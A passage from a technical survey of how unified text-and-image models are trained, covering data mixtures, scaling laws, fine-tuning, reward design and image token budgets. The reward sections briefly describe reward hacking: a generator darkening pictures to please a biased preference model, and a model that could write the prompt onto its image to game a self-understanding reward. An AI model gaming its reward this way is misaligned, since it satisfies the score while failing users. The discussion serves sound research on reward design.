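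Interleaved documents, such as recipes and picture books, alternate text and pictures. A model trained on them learns to keep its subject consistent over a long sequence. In *SenseNova-U1.5*, tutorials, everyday scenes and picture-book stories make up about 44% of the interleaved data, infographics 29%, and sequences taken from video 19%. The remaining 8% includes written reasoning between the steps. Tong and colleagues left interleaved documents out of their experiments, so their findings about data mixtures may not apply to this kind of data.

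An editing example has three parts: a source picture, an instruction and the result. For the cat in a hat, these are the photo, the words "add a hat", and the same photo with a hat in it. Few such triples exist naturally, so developers make them. SenseNova-U1.5's developers used a program to render some infographics before and after a change, which gave them exact control over what changed and what stayed the same. They produced others with generative models. About 15% of their editing examples include reference pictures, up to ten each, to teach the model to preserve a subject's identity.

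### How much data builders have used

The figures below for the models from Chameleon to Emu3.5 come from their developers' technical reports and announcements.

| Model | Training data disclosed |
|---|---|
| Chameleon (Meta, 2024) | 4.4 trillion tokens, seen about 2.1 times, or roughly 9.2 trillion in all |
| Emu3 (BAAI, 2024) | Text, images and video; no token total in the technical report |
| Janus-Pro (DeepSeek, 2025) | Counted in samples: about 90 million more for understanding than its predecessor, and 72 million synthetic images |
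| BAGEL (ByteDance, 2025) | About 5.1 trillion tokens, on top of the language model Qwen2.5 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent, 2025) | About 5 billion images and 6 trillion text tokens |
| Emu3.5 (BAAI, 2025) | Over 10 trillion tokens, mostly video frames and transcripts |
| SenseNova-U1 (SenseTime, 2026) | 3.45 trillion tokens, on top of a model that could already read images |
| SenseNova-U1.5 (SenseTime, 2026) | Counted in examples: 59 million more image-text pairs than U1, and 38 million editing examples |

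*LightFusion* (2025) presents a unified model trained on about 35 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of BAGEL's total. It needed so few because it joins two finished models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B for understanding and the video generator Wan2.2 for drawing. Alibaba trained the language model underneath Qwen2.5-VL on 18 trillion tokens, about 500 times LightFusion's figure. The 35 billion tokens cover only the training that connects the two models. That figure is useful to someone who can download the same models, but it doesn't measure how much data a unified model needs altogether. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) also has a small total of 65 billion tokens (10 billion of them for generation) because it starts from the finished language model Qwen3-1.7B.

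Training token totals would be hard to compare even between two models trained from scratch, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same image. A 512×512-pixel image takes 1,024 tokens in Chameleon and 256 in SenseNova-U1. Some totals also count every pass over the data, while others count each item once.

### Captions seem to do more harm than pictures

Adding image data to a language model's training could make the model write worse. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion text tokens alone, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. On held-out web text, the model trained with plain video had the best perplexity, slightly better than the text-only model's. The model trained with MetaCLIP, a large collection of web images with their original captions, had the worst. A mixture of video, MetaCLIP and action-labelled clips did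 only slightly worse than text alone. On a second collection of writing, which was less like the training text, the models trained with added data did less well relative to the text-only model, but their ranking stayed the same.

If video is harmless and captioned pictures are not, the captions are an obvious suspect. Captions are short and full of nouns, so a model that learns to predict them is practising a different sort of writing. To measure how different, the researchers took 100,000 samples of web text and 100,000 captions from each source and converted each sample to a vector with an embedding model, which places texts with similar content close together. They then averaged the vectors within each collection and calculated the cosine distance between the averages $a$ and $b$:

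$$d=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The original MetaCLIP captions were the closest to web text, at a distance of 0.196. Captions from the stock-photo company Shutterstock came next at 0.215, and captions rewritten by a vision-language model were furthest away at 0.286. Perplexity worsened as distance grew. The rewriting instructions, which asked for one or two dense sentences and forbade starting with "A", "An" or "The", may explain part of the gap.

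Three caption sources are very few for a correlation, and an average vector doesn't measure how varied a collection is. Tong and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. *More Than Seeing* (2026) supports the part of it that says the images are not the cause. It trained models of several sizes with and without the visual content of a multimodal collection, and found that this barely affected their learning of plain text. However, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that video and photographs, mostly without captions, slightly worsened text prediction, though its runs were only about a tenth as long. Captions seem likely to be the larger cause, and it is fairly clear that both effects are small.

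Understanding and generating images benefit from different training data. Rewritten captions improved answers to questions about pictures, while Shutterstock's attractive photos improved generation. Tong and colleagues therefore trained the model to describe images with MetaCLIP data and to generate them with Shutterstock data, which kept the strengths of both.

General data was also surprisingly useful for picture questions. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of picture questions plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or caption pairs beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of picture questions alone. So a builder who wants better answers about charts, for example, should not devote all the training tokens to chart questions.

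### Choosing the mixture

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* contains the most thorough public search over mixtures. Each run used a trillion tokens, divided among text, understanding and generation. The researchers first varied the text share from 10% to 90%, then varied the balance between understanding and generation with text fixed at 50% and at 70%. Some of the results:

| Text / understanding / generation (%) | Text perplexity (lower is better) | Picture questions (higher is better) | DPG-Bench (higher is better) | Image loss (lower is better) |
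|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 45 / 45 | 19.27 | 32.7 | 0.326 | 0.2984 |
| 50 / 5 / 45 | 16.05 | 35.0 | 0.358 | 0.2785 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 15.98 | 37.0 | 0.385 | 0.2804 |
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 16.00 | 38.2 | 0.420 | 0.2874 |
| 50 / 45 / 5 | 16.03 | 37.8 | 0.392 | 0.2931 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 15.65 | 38.1 | 0.401 | 0.2934 |
| 70 / 25 / 5 | 15.68 | 38.5 | 0.450 | 0.2868 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 15.48 | 35.8 | 0.336 | 0.2894 |

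The chosen mix was 70% text, 25% image understanding and 5% image generation, which scored best on answering questions about images and on following prompts. The reasoning was that text and understanding data both help a model generate images, while generation data does little for text or understanding.

The table is stronger evidence that 5% generation data is enough than that 5% is best. Cutting generation data from 10% to 5% raised the DPG-Bench score by 0.049 when text made up 70% of the mixture, but lowered it by 0.028 when text made up 50%. With one seed per mixture, differences of that size may be mostly noise. Image loss was lowest with 45% generation data.

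A larger test trained the 13.5-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts design on two trillion tokens. The 70/25/5 mixture, which has one-fifth as much image-generation data as the 50/25/25 mixture, improved text perplexity from 11.97 to 11.67 and the score on questions about pictures from 41.42 to 43.08. The model also followed prompts slightly better, raising its DPG-Bench score from 0.676 to 0.689. Image loss worsened from 0.261 to 0.272, and the pictures were slightly less realistic. Their Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), rose from 5.131 to 5.234.

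The limited number of images makes this result less surprising. The researchers had about 350 million captioned images, each 256 tokens long. If a typical caption adds 30 tokens, one pass through the collection takes about 100 billion tokens, which is five percent of two trillion. The 50/25/25 model used 500 billion tokens for generation, so it trained on each image about five times. The experiment therefore shows that repeating images adds little, but it didn't test whether another 400 billion tokens of new images would add more.

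SenseTime, by contrast, used about two-thirds of its 3.45 trillion tokens for generation, editing and interleaved output, judging by the sampling ratios in *SenseNova-U1*. That doesn't contradict the Meta result, because SenseNova-U1 started with a model that already had its language and most of its understanding. Counting the tokens used to train that starting model would make the share for image generation much smaller. SenseTime also wanted large, detailed pictures, while Meta's were 224 pixels wide. Tong and colleagues found that the need for image data grows faster with model size than the need for text, so a share that suits 1.5 billion active parameters may be too low for a much bigger model. To get better pictures, Meta's researchers recommend raising the generation share late in pretraining or adding a separate generation stage.

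### When to introduce images

Many developers teach a model language first and add images later. The mixture-search study tested this approach by training five models on a trillion tokens each, starting with 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text alone. The rest of each run was half text and half images. The later images were introduced, the worse the model performed on nearly every visual task. Performance on text improved a little with a longer text-only phase, but hardly at all after 600 billion tokens.

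This comparison confounds the timing of image training with the amount of image data. A model that starts on images immediately trains on 500 billion tokens of image data, while one that starts after 800 billion tokens trains on only 100 billion. Some of the decline must come from training on less image data.

The two-trillion-token test was meant to fix this. The late model saw no images for the first 60% of training, and the researchers then packed them more densely so that it saw the same total. The early model still did better on text perplexity (11.97 against 12.25), questions about pictures (41.42 against 40.66) and DPG-Bench (0.676 against 0.672). The late model was slightly ahead on GenEval and on reading text and charts. These gaps are small, and the packing complicates the comparison. Images were meant to make up half of the two trillion tokens, but the last 40% of the run has room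 for only 800 billion. Unless the later batches were larger, that stretch had no room for plain text, and the late model's weaker text score could come from forgetting.

Forgetting did matter when the researchers separated the tasks completely. They trained models on text, understanding and generation in three consecutive stages, trying all six possible orders, and compared them with a model trained on everything together using the same total data. The jointly trained model did better on almost every measure. Mixing 12.5% of earlier data into the later stages closed only a small part of the gap. Starting with vision, as infants do, gave no overall advantage.

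### Vision laziness

The researchers also looked inside late-trained models for an explanation. They took text-only models at the same five points, from 0 to 800 billion tokens, and trained each on another 200 billion tokens, half of them images. This time every model got the same amount of image data, and each started with new, random feed-forward layers for images. One set of models learned to draw and another learned to write captions. Four measurements fell as the text-only phase got longer:

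- the size of the image feed-forward layers' output, averaged over training;
- the size of the embeddings (the input vectors) for the two markers that open and close an image;
- the size of the image feed-forward layers' output when the finished model draws or captions a picture;
- the share of attention that goes to image tokens, from other image tokens during drawing and from text during captioning.

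For the third, they used the root mean square $\lVert h\rVert_2/\sqrt{n}$ of an output $h$ with $n$ numbers, which makes outputs of different lengths comparable. The paper calls the overall pattern "vision laziness", in which a model with well-developed language relies on what usually goes with the words and learns less from the picture. If asked what hat a cat is wearing in a photo, such a model might name the kind that captions usually mention, even if the photo shows a bowler.

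The attention measurement is the most convincing of the four, because a model can't use a picture it doesn't attend to. The marker measurement is the weakest. The markers never appear in plain text, and the optimizer uses weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. If weight decay applies to the markers' embeddings, a longer text-only phase would shrink them regardless of what the model later learned about images. Small outputs can also carry plenty of information. Nobody has yet shown that increasing these quantities in a late-trained model improves its performance on images, so laziness may be a symptom of late training more than the cause of the model's weaker scores.

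### The case for starting from a finished language model

For most builders, the benefits of introducing images early don't justify the cost of pretraining a new model. In the large test, early introduction improved text perplexity by 0.28 and scores on questions about pictures by less than a point. Builders who start from a finished language model get one that other developers have already trained on many trillions of tokens and taught to follow instructions. Early introduction matters mainly to the few companies that are about to pretrain a new model anyway, because it adds little to their costs.

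LightFusion is an example of what a small training budget can achieve. Its developers kept the layers of both source models and added new attention layers between them, which pass information among the text, the image features and the unfinished picture. The new layers output zero at first, so the combined model starts out behaving exactly like its two parts, and the layers gradually begin to affect its output during training. The developers froze the understanding half, so it kept all of Qwen2.5-VL's scores, and trained the rest for 70,000 steps on about 45 million examples. They raised the share of high-quality pictures in the second stage of training and the share of editing examples in the third.

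LightFusion scored 0.91 on GenEval and BAGEL scored 0.88, with a language model rewriting the prompts for both. LightFusion also led on the editing benchmark ImgEdit (3.77 to 3.20), but trailed on DPG-Bench (82.16 to 85.07) and on a second editing benchmark. These are good results for 35 billion tokens of training. But the frozen half of the model can't learn from generating images, so this recipe gives up any benefit that generation might have for understanding.

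SenseNova-U1 combines staged and joint training. Its developers adapted the reading half on 0.75 trillion tokens, then froze it and trained the drawing half on 1.38 trillion, starting with small pictures and moving to larger ones. They then trained both halves together on 1.19 trillion tokens. Similar staged training did badly in Meta's experiment, but here freezing protects the reading half while the drawing half learns, and the joint stage comes at the end. The developers note that the joint stage had nearly converged within 40,000 of its 84,000 steps, so a builder using the same method might be able to cut a good part of that stage.

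### Fine-tuning and rewards for better pictures

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its data, including ugly pictures and misspelt signs. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate better examples. SenseNova-U1 used 0.13 trillion tokens for this stage, under 4% of the total, with the same mixture of tasks as the stage before.

Reinforcement learning goes further by scoring the model's own pictures. In the method that SenseTime used, the model draws a group of pictures for one prompt, 16 in most of its runs. A scoring program gives picture $i$ a reward $R_i$, which training converts into an advantage:

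$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then makes pictures with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Flow matching normally turns the same starting noise into the same picture, so the program adds randomness during generation to produce a wider range of pictures to learn from.

Spelling is easy to score. A text-recognition program reads the picture, and the reward compares the words it finds with the requested ones. If the prompt asks for $G$ words, the picture contains $P$ words and $M$ of them match, the reward is

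$$R_{\text{text}}=\frac{M}{G+P-M}$$

If a shop sign should read "open daily" but the picture shows "open open daily", then $G=2$, $P=3$ and $M=2$, because the extra "open" matches nothing, and the reward is 0.67. Beauty is harder to score, and builders usually rely on a model trained to predict human preferences. SenseNova-U1's developers noticed that their preference model tended to favour dark backgrounds. An image generator trained on that reward can raise its score by darkening its pictures, whether or not users want that, which researchers call reward hacking.

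The U1.5 team found that training for beauty alone could make text harder to read. They trained four separate experts, for appearance, lettering, infographics and editing, each with suitable rewards. One step for the infographics expert used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of pictures where one is marked as better and needs no scoring during training. The editing expert's reward is the lowest of several scores, including how well it carried out the instruction and preserved everything else, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another.

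The team then combined the experts in one model through distillation. The student model starts drawing a picture, the program stops it at some point, and both the student and the relevant expert predict the direction from there. The loss is the squared difference between the two predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_{\text{student}}(x_t,t,c)-v_{\text{expert}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

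Here $x_t$ is the student's own unfinished picture, and $c$ is the prompt plus any source images. The expert therefore corrects the student on pictures that the student itself produces. This final step took only 800 updates.

A unified model offers a reward that an ordinary image generator doesn't have, because it can read its own pictures. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, gave a model each picture it had drawn and measured how probable it then found the original prompt. For a prompt of $L$ tokens $T_1,\dots,T_L$ and a picture $I$, the reward is

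$$R=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_\theta(T_j\mid I,T_1,\dots,T_{j-1})\right)^{1/L}$$

If the prompt describes a cat in a hat and the picture has no hat, the word "hat" gets a low probability, which lowers the reward. The exponent $1/L$ stops long prompts from scoring lower just because they have more words.

X-Omni, a token-sequence model with a diffusion decoder, was trained this way using 50,000 written prompts and no outside pictures. Its GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.81 and its DPG-Bench score from 84.08 to 85.68. The largest gain was in giving each object the right attributes, where the score rose from 0.26 to 0.58. The training prompts stressed positions, quantities and details, much as GenEval does, so the gain on other requests may be smaller.

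Pan and colleagues criticise other rewards as easy to hack, but theirs could be hacked too. A picture with the prompt written across it would presumably make the prompt very easy to predict. The penalty for drifting from the original model discourages this but doesn't rule it out. The reward also can't correct mistakes that the model fails to detect. If the model confuses left and right when interpreting images, training will reinforce drawing them the wrong way round.

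### Training on other models' pictures

Many developers train on synthetic pictures because they are cheap, match their prompts well and cover things that are rare on the web. Janus-Pro's image-generation training used equal parts synthetic and real pictures. LightFusion's data includes GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M, a set of editing examples made with OpenAI's image model, and about 4.5 million of its developers' own synthetic examples.

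A model trained this way tends to reproduce patterns from the model that made the pictures, including errors that no filter catches. If OpenAI's model slightly redraws a face whenever it adds a hat, a model trained on those examples learns to change the face too. SenseNova-U1.5's developers put real and synthetic pictures through the same filters for quality, correct text and variety, which should remove obvious failures. A small bias shared by all the pictures is harder to remove, because no single picture looks wrong.

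Variety can also shrink from one generation of models to the next. Alemohammad and colleagues, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), repeatedly trained image generators on the output of earlier ones and found that quality or diversity declined unless each generation also got enough fresh real pictures. Training a weak model once on a stronger model's output is less extreme and may well improve it. But as synthetic pictures spread across the web, even builders who try to collect only real pictures will train on some synthetic ones.

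## Choosing model size and training length

After choosing the design and the data, a builder must divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training length. For language models, researchers usually do this with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many small training runs that predicts the results of larger ones. The choice is harder for unified models because the best division for text may not be the best one for images.

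### Comparing models at equal computation

Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total computation is therefore

$$C\approx 6ND$$

A budget of $10^{21}$ operations can train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 111 billion tokens, or a model with 3 billion parameters on about 56 billion tokens. In a mixture of experts (MoE), $N$ counts only the parameters that each token uses. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) drops the factor of six and counts the operations per token directly.

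Loss usually falls with both quantities in roughly this way:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Training cannot reduce the loss below $E$. The second term is the loss from the model being too small, and the third is the loss from having too little data. Researchers fit $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to their runs.

A run is compute-optimal if no other division of the same computation gives a lower loss. To find such runs, researchers choose a budget and train models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows. Plotted against the logarithm of $N$, the losses form a U, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest see too little data. The bottom of a fitted parabola gives the best size for that budget. Repeating this at several budgets gives a series of best sizes, which tend to follow power laws:

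$$N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{a},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{b},\qquad a+b=1$$

The exponents add up to one because $N$ times $D$ must grow in proportion to $C$. Minimising the loss formula at a fixed budget gives $a=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ and $b=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. So $a$ and $b$ describe how to divide extra computation between $N$ and $D$, not how quickly the loss falls.

DeepMind researchers popularised this method in 2022 with a language model called Chinchilla. They found that both exponents were close to 0.5, so with a hundred times more computation, the model should be about ten times larger and trained on about ten times more text.

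### Image data has to grow faster than text

Tong and colleagues applied the method to unified models trained from scratch. They measured text loss on held-out web pages, and image loss as the flow-matching error on the SigLIP 2 features of held-out photos. The last two columns below follow from their exponents.

| Fit | Size exponent $a$ | Data exponent $b$ | Model growth for 100 times the computation | Data growth for 100 times the computation |
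|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, language | 0.47 | 0.53 | 8.7 times | 11.5 times |
| Dense model, vision | 0.37 | 0.63 | 5.5 times | 18 times |
| MoE, language | 0.41 | 0.59 | 6.6 times | 15 times |
| MoE, vision | 0.36 | 0.64 | 5.2 times | 19 times |

A dense model is one in which tokens don't choose among experts. In a unified model, text and images share one network, so the useful comparison is how much of each kind of data a model of a given size needs. From $N\propto C^{a}$ it follows that $C\propto N^{1/a}$, and putting that into $D\propto C^{b}$ gives

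$$D_{\text{opt}}\propto N^{b/a}$$

For dense models, $b/a$ is $0.53/0.47\approx1.13$ for language and $0.63/0.37\approx1.70$ for vision. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{D_{\text{vision}}}{D_{\text{language}}}\propto N^{1.70-1.13}=N^{0.57}$$

Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies this ratio by $100^{0.57}\approx14$, and going to 1 trillion multiplies it by $1000^{0.57}\approx51$. Tong and colleagues give these multiples only for dense models. The same calculation with their MoE exponents gives $0.64/0.36-0.59/0.41\approx0.34$, so the ratio grows about 5-fold at 100 billion active parameters and about 10-fold at 1 trillion. The MoE narrows the gap almost entirely because its language exponent is much higher than the dense model's, since its vision exponent hardly differs.

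These multiples are relative to a 1-billion-parameter model and don't specify the starting ratio. If a model of that size does best with one image token for every ten text tokens, a 100-billion-parameter model would need fourteen image tokens for every ten text tokens under the dense fit, and about five under the MoE fit.

Tong and colleagues write that the builder of a dense model must either undertrain on images or spend excessive computation overtraining on text. This holds if the mixture of text and images stays fixed as the model grows. The builder can also raise the share of images, which avoids overtraining on text but still requires the extra computation and images. At 1 trillion parameters, they expect the images alone to need more data and computation than language pretraining uses today.

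### One unified model or two separate ones

The same experiments included models trained only on text and models trained only to generate pictures from text. These are the results at $10^{21}$ operations, where FID is the Fréchet inception distance between generated and real pictures.

| Measure | Unified model | Single-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense: perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 13.3 | 13.6 |
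| Dense: perplexity on a second text collection (lower is better) | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| Dense: DPG-Bench (higher is better) | 0.622 | 0.598 |
| Dense: FID (lower is better) | 39.3 | 41.5 |
| MoE: perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| MoE: FID (lower is better) | 39.2 | 39.8 |

The dense unified model did slightly better on everything, while the MoE model did slightly worse on text and slightly better on images. The text differences are small and in opposite directions, so combining the two tasks seems to hurt performance very little at this scale.

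How much compute a unified model saves is less clear, because the paper's description of its method doesn't specify whether the model's $10^{21}$ operations cover all its tokens or only the kind being compared. If they cover all of them, the unified model learned both text and images with the training compute of one single-purpose model. If they cover only one kind, it took about as much training compute as two separate models would, and the main benefit is having a single network to run. This ambiguity doesn't affect the exponents as long as the mixture of text and images is fixed.

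### How reliable the exponents are

The largest scaling runs used about $10^{21}$ operations. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about $3.8\times10^{25}$, or 38,000 times as many. The figures for 1 trillion parameters extrapolate even further. On the dense fits, going from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters multiplies the optimal computation by about 2.4 million for language and about 130 million for images. If either fitted line curved slightly, the 51-fold figure would change greatly.

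The exponents also depend on how researchers estimate them. *More Than Seeing* analysed one set of runs in two ways, by fitting U-shaped curves and by taking the lowest loss that any run reached at each budget. For text, the first method gave a size exponent of 0.65 and the second gave 0.58. Adding that difference of 0.07 to both of Tong and colleagues' size exponents for dense models would leave the gap between them unchanged but cut the 14-fold figure to 7-fold.

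The data mixture also affects the size exponent. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, studied MoE models that read images but write only text. As they raised the amount of multimodal data from 0.1 to 0.3 tokens per text token, the size exponent for that data fell from 0.686 to 0.622. Their language exponent stayed close to 0.65, while Tong and colleagues found 0.41 for theirs. Because these two studies of MoE models differ so much on language, either team's exponents would need to be checked before being used for a new design.

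A model can need a lot of data even when its data exponent is low. In *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models*, Bethune, Turrisi and colleagues (2026) trained 262 models that generate text, images and audio by filling in masked tokens, with budgets of up to $10^{22}$ operations. Their data exponent was 0.45, lower than Chinchilla's, but a 3-billion-parameter model still needed at least 480 billion tokens, eight times as many as the Chinchilla rule gives, because the curve started much higher.

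### A second study finds no gap

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted a law to 268 runs on text, images and audio. Their MoE models had up to 8.3 billion parameters and trained on up to 150 billion tokens, which puts the largest runs at roughly $2\times10^{21}$ operations. For each kind of data $m$, the loss is

$$L_m=E_m+\frac{A_m}{\left[N\,e^{c_m(1-h_m)}\right]^{\alpha_m}}+\frac{B_m}{\left[U_m\,\phi_m(r_m)\,e^{\sum_{k\neq m}v_{k\to m}h_k}\right]^{\beta_m}}$$

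This is the ordinary law with three corrections, the first of which accounts for shared capacity. Here $h_m$ is the share of training tokens of kind $m$, and a negative $c_m$ means other data takes up room in the network. If images make up 10% of the tokens, the image loss is the same as if the model had only 47% of its parameters, compared with 66% for text at the same share.

The second correction accounts for repeated data. $U_m$ is the number of unique tokens, $r_m$ is the number of passes through them, and $\phi_m$ converts those passes into an equivalent amount of new data. In the fit, a second pass over the same images is worth 63% as much as new data, a third pass 23%, and a fifth 3%.

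The third is for transfer, and $v_{k\to m}$ measures how much data of kind $k$ helps or hurts kind $m$. Text and images hurt each other about equally. Adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens raises the text loss about as much as removing 50 billion text tokens would.

For vision, $\alpha$ is 0.50 and $\beta$ is 0.51. For text, both are 0.34. Each pair gives an even split between model size and data, so in this study the data needed grows no faster for images than for text. Image loss falls faster than text loss as model size or data grows, but that doesn't affect the split.

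The two vision losses measure different things, which may explain why this result appears to contradict that of Tong and colleagues. Khandelwal and colleagues cut images into discrete tokens with the tokenizer from Emu3.5, which has about 131,000 codes, and the model predicts them one at a time. Half the image data has the picture before the caption and half has the caption first. The loss also counts the words in the captions, so it reflects both generating images and writing captions. Its floor of 5.67, compared with 1.91 for text, suggests that image tokens account for most of it.

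The mixture hides a difference between the tasks. When the researchers refitted part of the law to each task separately, text data helped the model describe images (a transfer coefficient of +0.40) but hurt its prediction of image tokens (−0.72). They didn't list $\alpha$ and $\beta$ among the refitted terms, so the even split remains untested for image generation alone.

Khandelwal and colleagues also count every parameter, including embeddings and experts that a token doesn't use. From their smallest model to their largest, the total grows about 18-fold, but the number of active parameters grows only about 10-fold. Counting only active parameters would move the split roughly 0.05 towards data for both text and vision, so this difference in counting can't explain why one team found a gap between the two and the other didn't. The image tokens and the loss more likely explain it, though the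 studies also differ in their data and number of experts.

The law predicted losses well on larger runs that the team had held back. Eight of nine predictions were within 2.6% of the actual losses, across a model with 12.6 billion parameters and two runs that continued from a text-only model. This is good evidence for the law in this set-up, but Khandelwal and colleagues warn that other tokenizers, objectives and designs could change the coefficients. They offer a method for fitting such laws rather than a universal recipe.

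### Why a small share of generation data can be enough

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a mixture of 70% text, 25% understanding and 5% generation data scored better on prompt-following benchmarks than one with five times as much generation data. This result is still compatible with the finding that images need a lot of data, for several reasons.

The first is model size. The 5% result comes from models with 1.5 billion active parameters, near the bottom of the size range in which Tong and colleagues project a growing need for image data. If 5% is about right at that size, the MoE exponents would imply roughly four times as much image data relative to text at 100 billion active parameters.

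The two papers also count image data differently. In Tong and colleagues' training, every picture in a sequence adds to the flow-matching loss, even when it comes before its caption, so their vision data includes pictures used for understanding. In the 70/25/5 mixture, 30% of the tokens come from image-caption pairs, and the 5% covers only the pairs with the caption first. If the later study trained the same way, as its shared framework suggests, its understanding data also taught the model what pictures look like. Either way, with the amount of generation data fixed, adding up to 200 billion tokens of understanding data clearly lowered the image loss.

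Repeated images probably explain part of the result too. The 25% model made about five passes over its images and the 5% model made one, but by Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, those five passes are worth only about twice as much as the single pass. This is a rough estimate because the formula is based on a different kind of image token.

Finally, GenEval and DPG-Bench measure how well a model follows the prompt, and a model can learn much of that from text and captions. The loss covers everything in the features, including textures and lighting that no prompt mentions. The 5% model was slightly worse on image loss (by 0.011) and FID. We would expect this if vision needs a lot of data, but the evidence is weak because the same paper's smaller runs with 70% text showed a larger difference in the opposite direction, with an image loss of 0.300 for 15% generation data and 0.287 for 5%.

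### What a lower image loss means for the pictures

A lower flow-matching loss means the model predicts the features of unseen pictures more accurately, averaged over every level of noise. The loss can't reach zero, because many different pictures fit the same caption and the same noisy starting point. Losses can be compared only between models with the same encoder and the same test pictures. The loss also doesn't measure how well the decoder turns features into pixels. If SigLIP 2's features don't record the exact stripes of the user's cat, a model could predict those features perfectly and the system would still draw the wrong stripes.

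Large improvements in loss tend to come with better pictures. The one-trillion-token runs in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* had image losses of 0.28 to 0.30 and DPG-Bench scores of 0.33 to 0.45. Its MoE models, trained for twice as long, had losses of 0.26 to 0.27 and scores of 0.67 to 0.69.

Small improvements in image loss are much less informative. Across the 21 mixtures in the one-trillion-token search, the correlation between image loss and DPG-Bench score is only about −0.2, where −1 would be perfect agreement. The mixture with the lowest loss had a below-average score, and the one with the highest score had an ordinary loss. Some of this is noise, because each mixture had only one run and the loss came from only 1,000 test samples.

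The same thing happens with models that read images but only write text. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) found that adding images late in training lowered the loss on captions, but the lower loss did not bring better scores on vision benchmarks. So a scaling law fitted to image loss can help a builder choose between budgets that differ by a factor of ten, but it is a poor guide to whether users would notice the difference between two similar data mixtures.

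### Planning a training run

Given the dense and MoE fits, teams should expect the image share to rise with model size, and should not copy a mixture from a 1.5-billion-parameter experiment into a model fifty times larger. Published exponents are too uncertain to determine how fast the share should rise. A team with a large budget should run its own equal-computation comparison at three or four small budgets, using the encoder and loss it plans to use. It should also score pictures from each run, since the model size with the lowest image loss may not produce the best pictures.

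Compute-optimal sizes are only a starting point, because they minimise training compute but ignore the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model for longer than the optimum. This also suits image data in a unified model, because images benefit more from extra data than from extra parameters in Tong and colleagues' fits.

Builders who want to protect text quality should allow for some additional computation. Wu and colleagues estimated that with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token, their models needed 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% more total computation to match the text loss of a text-only model. Adding the multimodal tokens to the original run would increase computation by 10%, 20% and 30%, which is enough to match that loss if the builder also readjusts the model size. These models didn't generate images, so a unified model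 may need more.

New images are more useful than repeated ones, and Khandelwal and colleagues advise against going much beyond two passes, though their own example shows that this isn't a strict limit. They used their scaling law to find the best mixture of 15 trillion training tokens for a model with 120 billion parameters, 29 billion of them active. The available data was 15 trillion different text tokens, 1 trillion image tokens and half a trillion audio tokens. The resulting mixture used only 9.7 trillion of the text tokens and made 2.6 passes over the images and 5.3 over the audio. With that much text already included, another pass over the images would, by the law's estimate, lower the average loss more than new text would. The example treats all three kinds of data as equally important, and it needs over 500 times more computation than the largest run on which the team tested the law.

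Most builders start from a finished language model, so two test runs by Khandelwal and colleagues are more useful to them than the scaling laws for training from scratch. Both runs continued training an 8.3-billion-parameter text model for 50 billion tokens. The text loss followed the prediction closely when 40 billion of those tokens were text, but when only 10 billion were, it jumped and had not settled by the end of the run. A builder who adds images to an existing model should therefore keep plenty of text in the mixture, or freeze the language layers as LightFusion's developers did.

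## Setting the token budget for each image

A trained model can use more or less computation on each image. The per-image token budget is the number of tokens, counting both image tokens and reasoning text, used to produce one image. Developers fix part of this budget when they choose how to turn images into tokens, and they often let users control the rest through settings such as "low" and "high".

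### What extra computation can repair

Suppose a user asks for a poster of the eight planets in order from the Sun, each labeled with its name. The model might produce illegible labels, put the planets in the wrong order, or leave out Mercury. These mistakes have different causes, so more computation helps only if it addresses the cause of the mistake.

| Way of spending more | What it can repair | What it usually can't repair |
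|---|---|---|
| More image tokens | Small text and fine detail | Wrong facts |
| More denoising steps | Blur and rough textures, up to a point | Wrong facts, or details the tokens can't hold |
| Reasoning text before drawing | Facts and composition | Illegible small text |
| Drafts that the model checks and revises | Missing or misplaced objects, visible spelling mistakes | Mistakes the model doesn't notice |
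| Several candidates, keeping the best | Chance failures | Mistakes that appear in every candidate |

A second attempt will probably include Mercury if the model left it out by chance. But if the model puts Saturn before Jupiter every time, more attempts waste money, though writing out the order first might fix the problem.

### What more image tokens cost

If each token covers a square with sides of $p$ pixels, a picture of height $H$ and width $W$ takes

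$$n=\frac{HW}{p^2}$$

tokens. Doubling the width and height of the picture therefore has the same effect on $n$ as halving $p$. Both multiply the number of tokens by four.

The cost grows faster than the number of tokens, because attention compares every token with every other. In a standard transformer layer whose vectors have $d$ entries, the number of arithmetic operations is about

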